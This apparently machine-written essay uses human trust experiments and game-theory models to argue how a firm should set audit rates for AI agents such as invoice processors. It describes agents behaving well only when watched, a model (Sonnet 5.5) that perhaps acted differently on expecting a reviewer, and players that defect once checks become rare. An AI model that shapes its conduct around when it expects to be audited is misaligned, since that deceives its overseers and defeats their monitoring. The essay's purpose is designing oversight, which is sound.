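A model whose weights stay fixed after training learns from a penalty only if the developers use the incident to retrain it or the agent keeps a memory of it. It may still act on what it expects to happen, as Sonnet 5.5 perhaps did when it read that a reviewer would come after it. The firm can't look up L in a contract, so it has to find out how the agent responds to different rates.

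### People who know when someone is watching

Experiments with people show that a record can mislead when the person under supervision knows which actions count. In *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018), pairs of participants played an investment game for at least ten rounds. In each round, an investor could pass points to a partner. The points quadrupled, and the partner chose how many to return. The investor learned the partner's choice immediately in some rounds, but only at the end of the experiment in others.

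When partners knew in advance which rounds the investor would see, they cooperated in 88 percent of those rounds and 35 percent of the rest. Investors also knew which rounds were which, but they still passed points in 83 percent of the unseen rounds, not significantly less often than in the seen ones.

Investors might have been investing to keep the relationship friendly, so a second experiment asked some of them to predict their partner's choice and paid them for correct answers. Their predictions for rounds they would not see were wrong 45 percent of the time, and 83 percent of those errors were too optimistic. Each time a partner behaved well in a visible round, investors became about 4 percentage points more likely to invest in an invisible one. They lost money in the invisible rounds, getting back about three Singapore dollars for every six they passed. In a third experiment, showing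 investors how other people's partners behaved didn't correct the mistake.

In other conditions of the first experiment, partners didn't know which rounds the investor would see. Overall, they didn't cooperate significantly more than partners with announced monitoring, but the visible rounds were representative of all rounds. More frequent monitoring did raise cooperation, from 74 to 85 percent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits of AI agents so that they don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

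The players were students with little money at stake, and the researchers imposed the monitoring. Schweitzer and colleagues suspect that supervisors who choose when to monitor may provoke different behaviour, since the choice can signal distrust. They also discuss older studies in which people gave less credit for good conduct when it occurred under a contract or close supervision. A clerk might similarly discount a record that an agent built under full checks, but a firm shouldn't rely on the clerk to do so.

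### Trust and inspections over a long relationship

In those experiments, nobody could adjust the monitoring as trust changed. A 2025 economic model of long relationships, such as foreign aid or outsourced manufacturing, allows this. A client uses an agent whose work is either good or bad. Quality tends to persist, and the agent's effort makes it more likely to be good. The client can observe quality only by paying for an inspection. It can't fine the agent or commit to future inspections, but it can stop using the agent's work. In this model, trust is the client's estimate of the chance that quality is good.

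After a successful inspection, the client trusts the agent so much that another inspection isn't worthwhile. The agent knows this and makes no effort. Trust gradually declines until the client starts inspecting at random, at a constant rate, and the agent makes some effort again. The inspections are random because the two sides' interests conflict. The agent works only if an inspection is likely enough, while the client inspects only if the agent may have been neglecting the work.

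If an inspection finds bad quality, trust collapses. The agent may then expect no further inspections and give up, in which case the client has no reason to inspect. Or the agent may work as hard as it can, and the client inspects after a set time to see whether quality has recovered. The agent's own reports can help then, because both sides want an inspection once quality has improved. They don't help when trust is high, because the agent would always send whichever report led to the fewest inspections.

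Cheaper inspections can harm this relationship because the client inspects more often, which shortens the unsupervised periods that make the relationship valuable to the agent. For some combinations of costs and benefits, the agent then stops making any effort. This result depends on the client being unable to commit to an inspection policy. A client that could commit would do better, either by inspecting at a fixed rate permanently while the agent always works, or by not using the agent at all. The model is therefore as much a reason to set a fixed minimum inspection rate as a reason to worry about cheap inspections, and that worry applies only to agents that gain from being left alone.

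### When fewer checks support cooperation

*Trust or Check?*, the 2026 theoretical study of users and AI developers, reaches the opposite conclusion about cheap checks. In its model, users and developers meet repeatedly and tend to copy strategies that have earned high payoffs. Developers supply either safe or unsafe systems. Some users always adopt a system, some never do, and some check every round. Trusting users check until they have seen a set number of safe rounds in a row (three in the main simulations), and then check one round in four.

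Three outcomes can last: users reject unsafe systems, widely adopt them, or widely adopt safe ones. The third is stable only if the penalty for supplying an unsafe system exceeds the cost of making it safe. When checks cost little, enough users stay watchful to keep developers supplying safe systems, but when checks cost a lot, users stop checking, developers switch to unsafe systems, and adoption eventually collapses. In a version of the model where users and developers learn by trial and error, even a small group of users who check occasionally helps to keep systems safe.

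Checks that take little effort do no harm in this model because they place no burden on a safe developer. But the model assumes that each developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so a few safe rounds are enough for the user to know that a developer is safe. It therefore leaves out agents that change their behavior once they are trusted.

Perret and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring, and they include a player that cooperates until it expects to be trusted and then defects. Even with this player present, allowing trust raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which the temptation to exploit a partner is greatest. Each check lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. As this loss grows, players who check every move lose out, and players who always defect take over. Trusting players check less often, so they avoid most of the loss, but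 they still punish a betrayal when they find one. Trust also helped in all three types of game they studied when players sometimes defected by accident.

This is a good argument against checking everything forever, but it doesn't justify checking almost nothing. When Perret and colleagues lowered the rate of checks made once trust was established from 25 to 4 percent, cooperation rose in the two milder games but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rare checks are risky because they give a player more time to exploit a trusting partner. By their formulas, if trust is established after three rounds of a 50-round game and a player then turns on its partner, it can exploit that partner for about 4 rounds on average at the 25 percent rate and about 21 at the 4 percent rate.

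Cooperation also survives in their model because one detected betrayal ends trust for the rest of the game. They list this as a limitation, along with the fixed checking rate and the assumption that all players are equally capable. An invoice agent might be much better at predicting the clerk than the clerk is at predicting it.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents?

The deterrence arguments all assume that an agent responds to its incentives, but language models do so unevenly. In tests with real models, *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* found that they almost always chose the report with the highest payoff when a table listed the payoffs. When the truthful report had the highest payoff but the models had to work this out from a description of the audit policy, they chose it much less often. A fixed minimum may therefore deter some agents less than the formula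 implies, and a firm shouldn't assume that an agent has understood the policy just because it was in the instructions.

In the models, each player is also a separate individual with its own reputation. But a firm might run fifty copies of one invoice agent with the same weights and instructions, which makes a shared bad habit easier to find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that an audit with a 32 percent chance of catching a given fault has a 69 percent chance of catching it at least once in three attempts. If each of the fifty copies took one shortcut and the firm audited 5 percent of payments, it would have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of the shortcuts.

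The firm should then treat the discovery as evidence about all fifty copies. Correcting only the copy it caught would leave the other forty-nine unchanged. If its developers instead used the incident to retrain the shared model, the discovery would affect every copy, so the loss from being caught would be larger than in a game between two individuals.

Because the copies share weights, fifty clean records under full checks are also weaker evidence than they would be from fifty independent agents. They all describe the same model under the same conditions. If less monitoring changes the model's behaviour, it may change in every copy at once. The firm could test for this by first lowering the checking rate for a few copies, giving them the same mix of invoices as the rest, and comparing fault rates before it lowers the checking rate for all of them.
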